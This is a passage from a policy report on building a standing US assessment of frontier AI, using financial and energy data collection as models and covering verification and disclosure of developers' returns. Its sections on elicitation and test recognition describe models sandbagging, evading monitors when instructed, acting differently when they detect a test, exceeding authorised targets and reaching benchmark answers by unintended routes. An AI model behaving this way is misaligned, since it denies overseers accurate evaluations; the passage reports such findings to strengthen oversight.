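The Office of Financial Research works for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main US financial regulators. Every year the office must send Congress an analysis of threats to the country's financial stability, its main research findings, and an account of its progress, according to its *OFR Releases 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025).

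The U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office* lets the Office of Financial Research require regular reports from any financial company to assess whether the company, or a market in which it trades, threatens financial stability. Officials don't have to suspect the company of breaking a rule. The European Commission would find such a request harder to justify, because most of its requests under the AI Act have to concern compliance.

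The director can also issue a subpoena, but only after stating in writing that the office needs the data to do its job, and after the office has coordinated with the company's main regulator. If the company ignores the subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and treat further refusal as contempt. The provision sets no fine of its own, so a company risks little by delaying until a court orders it to comply.

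The duty to coordinate is meant to spare companies from reporting the same thing twice. Before the office requires a report from a regulated company, it must consult the company's regulators and use their existing data whenever possible. A hostile regulator could perhaps use this duty to stall, but it still seems worth copying. AI developers already file overlapping reports in several states, and assessors who had to check those reports first could answer complaints about duplication.

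The office can share what it collects with the regulators on the council. This rule is looser than the clause suggested above for AI, which would stop agencies from using a developer's answers against it. Sharing probably does little harm when the data is a list of trades, because a company can't easily distort the price of a loan, but a developer can much more easily be vague when describing how an AI agent nearly caused serious damage.

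### The missing part of the repo market

The best test of these powers is the office's long effort to get data on repurchase agreements, or repos. A repo is a loan in which one party sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back later at an agreed price. The security serves as collateral. The lender usually pays a little less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut.

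A hedge fund that can borrow $98 against a $100 bond needs only $2 of its own money to hold it. If *h* is the haircut as a share of the bond's value, then

maximum leverage = 1/*h*

A 2% haircut lets the fund hold bonds worth up to 50 times its own money, and a zero haircut places no limit on how much it can hold.

Many repos go through a clearing house, which guarantees the deal, or a bank that manages the collateral. Regulators can get data on those repos from the clearing house or bank. In the rest, which regulators call non-centrally cleared bilateral repo (NCCBR), two companies deal directly and no central organisation has a record. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, had built up large debts this way. The Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), the rule that finally closed this gap in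 the data, says the fund had 75 counterparties, many of which reportedly didn't know its total exposure.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The office and the Federal Reserve launch a voluntary pilot |
| January to March 2015 | Nine banking groups report their trades on three days |
| 2016 | The office publishes the results, and the council calls for a permanent collection |
| February 2019 | A rule covers repos that go through the clearing house |
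| September 2019 and March 2020 | The repo market comes under stress, and regulators can't see large parts of it |
| June 2022 | Nine dealers report their trades on three days in a second pilot |
| January 2023 | The office proposes a compulsory daily collection |
| May 2024 | The office publishes the final rule |
| December 2024 | Securities dealers start to report |
| July 2025 | Other large borrowers join, which completes the collection |

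*The U.S. Bilateral Repo Market* (Baklanova, Caglio and colleagues, 2016) described the first pilot. On an average reporting day, the participants had lent about $1.6 trillion and borrowed about $1 trillion through some 700,000 outstanding trades. These trades made up roughly half of the estimated market.

The mistakes the pilot exposed were more useful than its totals. Officials had planned to collect data only on repos, but dealers told them that some clients preferred securities lending contracts, which could achieve the same economic result. Officials widened the pilot and found that, excluding trades within the same banking group, these contracts made up 43% of the value of dealers' cash lending. If officials had written a compulsory rule in 2014, they might easily have left these contracts out.

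The participants also used different names for the same counterparty, so analysts couldn't reliably add up what one hedge fund owed to everybody, the figure that had mattered most in 1998. Some firms kept the terms of a trade in one system and the counterparty's identity in another. One respondent's interest rates were so unreliable that Baklanova and colleagues left them out.

### What the 2024 rule requires

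The final rule covers financial companies whose borrowing and guarantees in this segment average at least $10 billion a day over a quarter. The office expected about 40 dealers to qualify at first and the collection to cover more than 90% of the segment's volume. By 11 a.m. on the next business day, a company sends up to 32 items of information about each trade, including the parties, the interest rate, the collateral and the haircut. It can stop reporting only after four consecutive quarters below the threshold.

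The office estimated the yearly cost to each company as follows:

3 hours × 252 business days × $131 an hour + $40 = $99,076

The $40 is for renewing the company's legal entity identifier, a standard code that avoids the problem of inconsistent names. For 40 companies, the total is about $4 million a year. This is probably too low for the first year, since it covers daily reporting but not building the systems. Several of the more than 30 comment letters on the proposal complained about the burden, but none included its own cost estimate. AI assessors should ask developers who make the same complaint to provide one.

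The comments did improve the rule. The office had proposed to give every company 90 days to comply once the rule took effect, but raised this to 150 days for dealers and 270 for the rest. It also dropped a question about netting (offsetting what two firms owe each other across several products), because respondents had warned that the terms varied so much that companies would interpret the question differently.

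The office was less willing to make concessions that would have reopened the data gap. It refused to limit the collection to loans backed by US government bonds, because other collateral is usually riskier. It kept trades between affiliates in the collection, since these can be an early sign that a dealer is running short of cash. It also rejected requests for a three-day deadline, because it had found that an existing collection with more daily trades worked well on a next-day schedule.

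One commenter argued that investment advisers already gave regulators extensive information about their exposures. The office replied that no other data collection recorded these trades individually and daily. It promised to publish only anonymised, combined or otherwise masked data. Agencies that receive the underlying records must protect them at least as well as the office does.

### What officials could see afterwards

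*Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (Office of Financial Research, 2025) reports that non-centrally cleared bilateral repo (NCCBR) averaged $5.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, out of a total repo market of $12.6 trillion. The estimate in the rule was $2.3 trillion for late 2021. *Risk.net* covered the finding under the headline *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*.

That headline exaggerates the surprise. The older figure was almost four years out of date, and the new collection includes many loans in euros, pounds and yen that companies began to report only in July 2025. The total for the whole market was about $700 billion, or roughly 6%, higher than previous estimates. That is still a large gap, but economists had already worked out most of the total from partial sources.

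They had known much less about who was borrowing and on what terms. *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) combined the new data with older collections and found that hedge funds borrowed $2.8 trillion and lent $1.0 trillion, which made them the largest net borrowers. Their haircuts in the uncleared segment were often zero.

A zero haircut may not be as alarming as it looks on the leverage formula, because a dealer might accept one when the fund has posted collateral on another trade that offsets the risk. Answers to the question about netting could have helped show how often this happens. The office was right to drop the question because companies would have answered it inconsistently, but it then had less context for interpreting a striking number.

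The data also changed the estimated effect of a separate reform. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, will require many repos against US government bonds to go through the clearing house by 2027. In the 2024 rule, the Office of Financial Research estimated that this would shrink the uncleared segment to between $300 billion and $600 billion. With the new data, its *A Closer Look at the U.S. NCCBR Market* (2026), quoted by Crane Data, found that only $1.5 trillion of the $5 trillion segment might move. About $3.5 trillion would then remain uncleared, roughly six to twelve times the earlier estimate.

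Part of the difference comes from the wider coverage, but about $2.2 trillion would remain even without the $1.3 trillion that firms had borrowed against foreign government bonds. An official who relied on the 2024 estimate would have expected the reform to remove most of the problem.

Frequent collection also helped. The share of the targeted loans going through the clearing house rose from about 55% in July 2025 to 72% at the end of the year, then fell to about 62% in early 2026, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026). Data collected only each December would have made the move to central clearing look much further along than it was.

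### Why it took a decade

Most of the delay came in the seven years between the results of the first pilot and the proposed rule. The office then took 16 months to turn the proposal into a final rule and another 14 months to bring in all the respondents. It had been able to require this data since 2010, so lack of legal power does not explain the delay.

The office spent some of that time on an easier collection, covering repos that go through the clearing house. It could get all the data from one organisation, and it finished that rule in 2019. Starting there was sensible because the collection covered a large part of the market and the office learned from it how to handle daily files.

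The office also laid off 40people in 2018 as part of a plan to cut its budget by a quarter, to about $76 million, according to Competition Policy International's *US*, relaying a Reuters report. No official has blamed these cuts for the delay, but an agency losing staff is unlikely to start its most demanding project.

Work sped up after the market stress of 2019 and 2020 drew attention to the gap, which central bankers, economists and large trading firms called a blind spot. In February 2022, the council backed a recommendation that the office look for ways to get the data. The second pilot followed four months later, and the proposal within a year. The techniques had hardly changed since 2015, so progress had probably been slow mainly because senior officials had no reason to make the work a priority.

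An AI assessor should not wait for a crisis to provide that reason. Even the 30 months from proposal to complete data would be too long, because a capability that doubles every eight months would grow about 13-fold in that time.

### The energy statisticians

During the 1973–74 oil embargo, US officials trying to manage shortages relied heavily on oil companies' own figures for stocks and supplies. Congress responded in 1976 by creating an Office of Energy Information and Analysis, and in 1977 it transferred that office's work to the new Energy Information Administration (EIA), part of the Department of Energy.

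The new office belonged to a larger agency, whose head held the power to collect information and might have kept it. The designers of an AI assessment could easily overlook this problem. According to PolicyRisk's *Establishment of Office of Energy Information and Analysis*, the 1976 law required the agency's head to delegate that power to the office's director, who could also enforce it. The director needed relevant professional experience, the President's nomination and the Senate's approval.

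EIA's main surveys are compulsory, and companies that ignore them can face civil penalties. It surveys a sample of oil companies every week and follows up with fuller monthly surveys, so traders get a quick estimate that EIA can later correct. The model mandate's short quarterly updates and full annual report would work much the same way.

The US Energy Information Administration's confidentiality promises vary by survey. For some surveys, it pledges, under a 2002 law on official statistics, to use the answers only for statistical purposes. For others, it relies on exemptions from freedom-of-information law, and other agencies may be able to obtain the answers for regulation or enforcement. AI developers should get the stricter pledge for data they supply only for an assessment.

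EIA's best-known protection is that, under the U.S. Code, its administrator can publish statistical and forecasting reports without anyone else in the US government approving their substance. The administrator also doesn't need anyone else's approval within the department to collect or analyse information. The law requires an outside professional audit of the agency's performance every year.

EIA notes that it must also comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which the White House budget office reviews federal surveys. An administration that can't edit EIA's reports might therefore still delay the surveys they rely on.

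The Office of Financial Research has narrower protection. Its director can testify to Congress without prior review by anyone in the administration, but the clause that allows this does not mention the written annual report. An AI assessor's testimony and written report should both be exempt from review, since many more people will read the report than watch the hearing.

### What to copy

A voluntary pilot is an easy way to find out which questions don't work. The first repo pilot asked nine firms for data on three days and revealed problems that might have ruined a compulsory daily collection. But agencies can also settle for voluntary participation instead of making a rule. An AI pilot should have an end date, after which the compulsory version begins unless the assessors explain publicly why it isn't ready.

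Publicly describing the data gap helped, though slowly. By the time the office proposed its rule, trading firms had been discussing the missing data for years, and most comment letters supported the collection. Companies may accept a request more readily when their own industry has already admitted that the information is missing. But the office's early papers set no deadline, and like the G20's list of data gaps, they show that experts can agree about a problem for a long time without solving it.

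The final rule defines each of its 32 items in a sentence or two, and the office published technical instructions with it. AI assessors need to be as precise. If they can't define a question well enough for two companies to interpret it the same way, they should keep it in the pilot and out of the compulsory return, though they can still ask about the subject in interviews.

The assessing body should have its own power to require data. CAISI now relies on agreements. A law could instead tell it to ask another agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, for help. That would be better than nothing, but the other agency would have its own priorities and could refuse. Congress avoided this problem in 1976 by making the transfer of powers compulsory.

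Funding an agency through industry fees does not fully protect it from fights over the federal budget. The Office of Financial Research is funded by fees from large financial companies, but in May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have ended that funding, as Risk.net's *Saved by the Byrd?* reported. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled against the provision, according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Silencing Government Warning Signals of an Economic Crash*.

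The Treasury then made deep cuts to the Office of Financial Research anyway. The Treasury budget document *Office of Financial Research* shows staff falling from 189 in 2025 to an estimated 72 in 2026, and spending falling from $100.5 million to an estimated $62 million in 2027. The New Republic's figures imply that only about 36 people would remain. Government Executive (2026) pointed out that cutting an office funded by industry fees does not reduce the deficit. One employee told the publication that the administration didn't want anyone to point out the risks. The Treasury did not comment.

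A fee therefore does little to protect the office if a department that dislikes its findings decides how much it can spend. The AI assessors would need control over their own budget, or at least a minimum budget that only Congress could lower.

The repo collection has survived so far, and the office published new findings from it in August 2026. Companies now send their files automatically, so the collection is less fragile than a project that depends on a few researchers. But the budget for research and analysis is due to fall by 42% between 2025 and 2027, twice as steep as the cut to the data centre's budget. The office may therefore have too few people to analyse its excellent daily data.

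### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial and energy officials started with units that everyone accepted, such as the dollar and the 42-gallon barrel of oil. Even so, the financial office spent years deciding which contracts to count. AI assessors have to define the unit as well as decide what to count, and defining it can be hard, as it is for the share of AI R&D that is automated.

Some of the catalogue's entries are much more like barrels of oil, because a developer can count them. They include the hours that its processors spend on training, the days that its agents work and the incidents that its monitors find. Processors differ in speed, so assessors would have to convert the hours into a common measure of computation, which is an ordinary technical problem. Reporting these figures could become compulsory almost at once, while the automation share stays in a pilot.

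AI also changes faster than repo contracts do. A repo in 2025 was much the same contract as a repo in 2015, so the office could take ten years and still ask a useful question, whereas a question about AI may be obsolete in two years. Assessors will have to revise their definitions regularly, and should collect data under both the old and new definitions for at least two quarters so that readers can tell whether a change in the data comes from the new definition or from a real trend.

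If one of 40 equally large dealers refuses to report, officials lose 2.5% of the market, but if one of five equally large AI developers refuses, they lose 20% of the field. Each developer therefore has far more bargaining power than any one dealer. A small group also makes confidentiality harder to protect. Even with nine respondents, Baklanova and colleagues had to leave some table cells blank to avoid exposing a single dealer.

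But a small group of companies is easier to work with. The assessors can visit each one, learn how it keeps its records and settle a disputed definition in one meeting. The office's experience supports this, since it finished the collection with a single respondent five years before the one with dozens.

Another difference is that every repo has two parties, whereas a developer's research has no counterparty. If both parties to a repo have to report, officials can compare their accounts, although the rule does not require matching transaction codes. Energy statisticians can likewise compare what refineries say they shipped with what storage companies say they received. Cloud companies can confirm how much computing power they supplied to a developer, but they don't know what share of the research AI completed unaided.

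Financial companies also had a reason to cooperate that AI developers lack. A bank that defies a subpoena may annoy the regulator that supervises it every day, so the office could manage with a subpoena that carries no fine. No federal agency supervises AI developers like this. An AI law would therefore need a penalty large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue, and the penalty should apply without a long court case.

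Legislators can avoid much of the repo delay by listing the countable figures in the law itself instead of leaving them to an agency's rule. The financial office gave dealers 210 days between publishing its rule and the first compulsory reports. If Congress passed an AI law with the same interval by March 2027, developers would have to file their first reports by the end of September. The automation share could follow in January 2028, the deadline in the catalogue, if the pilot produces a definition that two companies can apply in the same way.

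## Checking, protecting and publishing developers' data

Once developers submit their data, the assessors have to decide whether to believe the figures, who else can see them and how much to publish. To publish a quarterly update a month after the data arrives, they could divide the time as follows.

| Days after receipt | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Check that each return is complete, follows the common definitions and carries a signature |
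| 6–15 | Compare the figures with earlier returns and outside evidence, and question the developer |
| 16–20 | Draft the findings and record disagreements among the assessors |
| 21–25 | Let developers correct facts and object to the release of secrets |
| 26–30 | Check that no table exposes a company, then publish the report and deliver the annexes |

Testing models takes longer, so the assessors would do it throughout the year and put the results in the annual report. Developers could ask for narrow redactions, much as Anthropic can with METR, but they couldn't change a conclusion.

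### Checking the figures

Assessors should first check that each return follows the common definitions. Each return should come with a short note on how staff calculated the figures and what they have changed since the last quarter.

A senior executive should sign the return and promise that the company will keep the underlying records. Chief executives of US public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports in a similar way since 2002. Signing gives the executive a reason to ask where the figures came from, although it doesn't guarantee that they are true.

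Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States, but prosecutors have to prove that the person knew it was false. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests penalties for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. A company that promptly corrects an honest mistake should not be fined, because a fine would give its staff a reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

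Honest mistakes are fairly common. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached answers on a web research benchmark in unintended ways. After Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, eight answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

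Assessors can't trace every figure back to its source, but they can check a random sample. If a share *f* of entries is wrong and they check *k* entries, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of entries are wrong, checking 20 at random finds at least one error about 64% of the time, and checking 59 does so about 95% of the time. Random checks are good at detecting careless record-keeping but can easily miss a single false figure, so assessors should always trace the few numbers behind their main conclusions.

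Agencies should also repeat some of the developers' tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test that includes impossible tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. An agency would first want to know the number of runs, because a model that fails in none of *n* runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), or 3% after 100 runs. The agency would then write new tasks of the same kind, because the model may have learned to handle one familiar situation without learning the general rule.

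Compute is the easiest figure to compare with outside evidence. The number of operations in a period is

*C* = *n* × *r* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *r* their peak rate, *u* the share of that rate they achieve and *t* the time in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of it for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If purchase records show that a developer has those chips but it reports only 2 × 10²⁶ operations, either it achieved about 26% of the peak rate or it left something out.

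Electricity records can help settle the question. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the whole cluster would draw 140 megawatts, and a much lower reading would support the developer's account. But electricity use can't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, and a developer may rent more chips elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give government a list of their training hardware, cloud providers and data centre locations, which would make these checks much easier.

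A return may also differ from the company's own system card. The difference may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI, for example, warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. Assessors should ask for the exact version and test date before they accuse a developer of misreporting.

These checks do little to reveal a model that a company never listed. An employee might report it, so the assessors should offer staff a confidential way to do so. They should treat such a report as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, since the employee may have seen only part of the work. They should put any resulting question to several developers, along with routine questions, so that the company can't easily guess that an employee reported something.

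### Accurate results from weak tests

A true figure can still mislead if the test didn't bring out what the model can do. Evaluators call the effort to bring it out elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

At UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured one part of the problem in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

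| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

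The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. But newer models generally achieved more with large budgets, so a developer that always used the same small budget could make progress look slower than it was. In a separate set of short hacking exercises, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

Large budgets can also inflate a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and gave credit if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone who asks for medical advice can't easily pick the one good answer from several, so the lower score is more realistic for that use. But an attacker can often see at once whether a method has worked, so the higher score may better reflect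 the real danger.

Alongside scores at several budgets, developers should therefore report the number of attempts and any feedback the model received, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

More tokens won't reveal a model's full ability if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify those models. Training on a single correct example consistently restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Improvement after this training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, but the training is a good way to find out what a model can do, which matters more to a standing assessment. The agency needs permission to train the model further to use this method.

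OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI based this mainly on tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. These results give little reason to think that Astra deliberately underperforms on its own initiative, but assessors can't rely on its reasoning traces to rule that out.

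### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from UK AISI, showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked them which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

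Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so if the models answered honestly, the scores are probably an upper limit on what models notice without being asked. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some cases after Anthropic suppressed its internal awareness of being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht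 and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it was in a test had little effect on what it did.

Experiments that change a model's internal state are better evidence of cause than correlations. But they may overstate the effect in an ordinary test, and an effect in one model may not appear in another. Assessors should therefore measure the effect in each important model rather than apply a standard correction.

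Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from conversations in all six open models it studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signals hardly predicted which responses would contain one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar warning from Anthropic about that model. He agrees with the company that the problem isn't yet distorting results much, but expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

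Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

Assessors can show readers how much recognition might matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves in a share *o* of all tests. Then

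misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test = *o* / (1 − *a*)

If the model misbehaves in 1% of all tests, recognises 80% of them as tests and never misbehaves in those, its rate of misbehaviour in the rest is 5%. Assuming that all the misbehaviour falls in the unrecognised tests is pessimistic for a well-behaved model. Li and colleagues point out that models may also behave worse in a test because they detect that their actions have no real consequences.

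Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of whether models recognise that they are being tested beside safety results, and a standing assessment should do this. AISI has started to measure both. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to test whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. The best check on such tests is probably the incident rate from a developer's internal use of the model, where the work is real.

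### Who should receive what

Few readers need everything a developer submits. Kolt and colleagues divide the information into three categories and match each with the people who can act on it.

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, hardware, uses of the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near-misses | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
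| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

A developer would receive safety information about its competitors only if it contributed its own. Companies would never see one another's training methods, and assessors could remove names before telling other companies about an embarrassing incident. Government would normally get the version with names, but an individual agency needn't receive everything. A biosecurity agency, for example, could receive the biological test results without the list of data centres.

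Several of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, and developers would certainly like their training methods protected. The division is still sensible, because a rival that learns how an agent escaped its restrictions can fix the same flaw without knowing the other company's model architecture.

Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, because a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a trade secret. Their biological appendix also seems to allow too much sharing. It would give other developers evidence of a model's ability to identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents. Most of those developers need to know that the ability exists and how to test for it, but not the model's answers.

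The framework doesn't make the general public a recipient, so a standing assessment needs to add a public tier.

| Tier | Main readers | Content on biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Everyone | Trend in abilities, strength of safeguards, confidence and dissent |
| Confidential annex | President, committees, officials who need it | Each developer's scores and safeguard failures |
| Classified annex | Cleared officials and members of Congress | Steps that models make easier, and intelligence on groups that might try them |

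Officials should keep the two annexes separate, because company secrets lose much of their value within a year or two, while instructions for a weapon stay dangerous. If they put both in one classified document, a committee's economist might need a security clearance to read about computing budgets.

### Protecting the returns

US freedom-of-information law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency would have to justify withholding them, possibly in court. A reporting law should explicitly exempt individual companies' returns. It should also state that the exemption doesn't cover combined figures, the questions or the names of companies that failed to answer, so that officials can't hide these.

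Confidentiality has to apply inside government too. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* notes that the duty can cover releases to other agencies and to other units of the same agency. So a CAISI official who negotiates testing agreements shouldn't automatically see every developer's return. The strict confidentiality pledge that some energy surveys use would help prevent such access.

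Kolt and colleagues also propose legal safe harbours for companies that take part, because a duty to hand over safety results could discourage developers from running rigorous tests. The clause suggested earlier, which stops agencies from using a developer's answers against it, would provide such a safe harbour.

Companies can affect the quality of the data even when the law compels them to answer. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* says official statistics depend on respondents' goodwill even where business surveys are compulsory. A developer that found its secrets in a published table might answer the next request for data as vaguely as it could.

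To reduce the risk of a leak, the agency could keep company returns on a separate network, require two people to approve any export, and delete working files once an edition is final. Outside security testers should attack the system every year, and the agency should tell developers promptly about any breach. Companies already have to report their failures to government, and they will find that easier to accept if the agency also reports its own failures to them.

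### Publishing a total when three developers report

Removing names doesn't hide much when there are only a few developers. Suppose three developers report 60, 35 and 5 units of compute, and the assessors publish the total of 100. The second developer can subtract its own 35 and infer that the first used at most 65, which is 8.3% above the true figure. If it also knows that the third used between 3 and 7, it can infer that the first used between 58 and 62.

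Official statisticians use the p-percent rule to decide whether a total is safe to publish. According to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to these methods, they withhold a total *X* if

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions. The rule ensures that the second-largest company's estimate of the largest is wrong by at least *p* percent. In the example, the left side is 5. At *p* = 15 the right side is 9, so the assessors withhold the total. At *p* = 5 the right side is 3, so they publish it.

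They must keep *p* secret, as sdcTools stresses. If the second developer knew that the total had passed at *p* = 5, it could work out that the first developer used at most 65/1.05, or about 61.9 units, which is within 3.2% of the true figure.

Simpler rules give different results. A rule requiring only a minimum of three respondents would allow publication, but it does not account for what the second developer can infer. The US Economic Research Service adopted a stricter rule in 1989, which *Agency Practices* (1994) reproduces. It requires at least three respondents and that each have less than 60% of the total, unless a respondent over that limit gives written permission. The first developer has exactly 60%, so the total would narrowly fail this rule without that developer's permission.

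Raising the minimum number of respondents wouldn't reliably prevent disclosure either, even if there were enough frontier developers to meet a higher minimum. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022) found that a higher threshold can sometimes increase the risk of disclosure, and that clearer guidance on outputs can reduce that risk more effectively.

The assessors can still publish something useful in several ways. They could give a range, such as 75 to 125 units. The second developer would then know only that the first used at most 90 units, which is 50% more than it actually used. But if the total rose from 100 to 120, it would stay within the range and readers would miss the increase.

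An index shows how much a total has grown without revealing the total itself. If the total rises from 100 units to 130, the assessors publish a rise of 30% and keep both totals confidential. This suits a quarterly update, although one leaked total would let anyone calculate all the others. Assessors could also give Congress the exact totals immediately in the confidential annex and publish them after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors.

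The largest developer's consent may not be enough to publish a total. Under the p-percent rule, the assessors have to protect the largest company that hasn't consented. If the first developer consents, they have to protect the second, which used 35 units. The first can subtract its own 60 units from the total of 100 and infer that the second used at most 40, which is 14.3% too high. That is within 15%, so at *p* = 15 the assessors can't publish the total unless the second developer consents too. Under the 1989 rule, they would need permission only from the first.

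Foreign trade statisticians, by contrast, protect only companies that ask, because otherwise they would have to withhold much of what they collect. AI assessors could do the same for combined totals if they required any company that asked for protection to explain the harm it feared. The best compromise would probably be to publish an index each quarter and the exact total after a year, unless a developer justified a longer delay.

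Every extra table can undo this work. If the assessors published the total of 100 and, elsewhere, a total of 40 for developers without their own cloud business, anyone could subtract to find the first developer's 60. The assessors need to check all the tables in an edition against each other and against earlier editions.

### Public thresholds and secret tests

The p-percent rule is public, but the value of p is secret. Export-control practice is the reverse, with public thresholds and secret test methods, and De Mooy recommends it for the unpublished American framework.

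A developer can estimate the computation in a training run almost as easily as an engineer can read the length of an encryption key from a product's design, so companies can use a public compute threshold to work out whether they have to file a return. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", partly because companies can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, and later training can add abilities without crossing it. Officials would have to revise the threshold regularly and also cover models below it that tests show to be dangerous.

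This approach works less well for capabilities. Unlike the length of an encryption key, a model's score depends on how it is measured, including the token budget, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled. A threshold of 50% success on a secret test would mean little to a developer that didn't know those conditions. The agency should publish the ability it is testing, the conditions and the pass mark, and keep secret only the questions, the answers and any dangerous technical details. It could let a few outside scientists with security clearances inspect the secret part, because otherwise nobody independent would notice a bad question.

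De Mooy also suggests that officials who fail to publish required information should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. A standing assessment could apply the same rule to a late edition or a missing public section.

### Stating confidence and dissent

A finding should state how likely something is and, separately, how good the evidence is. Words alone are too imprecise for stating likelihood. In US intelligence reports, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while in reports from the UN's climate panel it means at least 66%. The assessors should choose one scale and print its numbers with every finding.

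Readers also need to know when a judgement has become less certain. Anthropic set a good example when it judged its Mythos 5 model to be below its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Reporting only the threshold result would have left out the most important information.

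Each finding should also state whether it relies on a developer's unverified claim, on records that the assessors checked, or on the agency's own tests. A complete one might read:

*It is likely (55–80%) that at least one internal model can carry out most steps of a cyber attack on a well-defended company without human help. Our confidence is moderate, because we repeated the tests of two developers but relied on the third developer's own results. One assessor puts the probability below 50%, because the simulated network had no active security team.*

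Assessors who disagree should be able to write their own paragraph, giving their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. The lead assessor shouldn't be able to delete a dissent, and a developer could ask only for secrets to be removed from it.

If a disputed finding is public, the dissent should be too. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies' classified estimate on Iraq's weapons included the State Department intelligence bureau's dissent about the nuclear programme. The public version didn't set out that dissent and dropped many of the caveats, so most readers got a more confident account than officials had.

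## Keeping the assessment independent and in existence

Besides leaving a dissent out of the public version, a government that dislikes a finding can delay the report, replace its authors, take old editions offline or stop collecting the data. US administrations have done or tried all four with climate reporting, so that history is a good guide to what an AI assessment might have to survive.

### The National Climate Assessment

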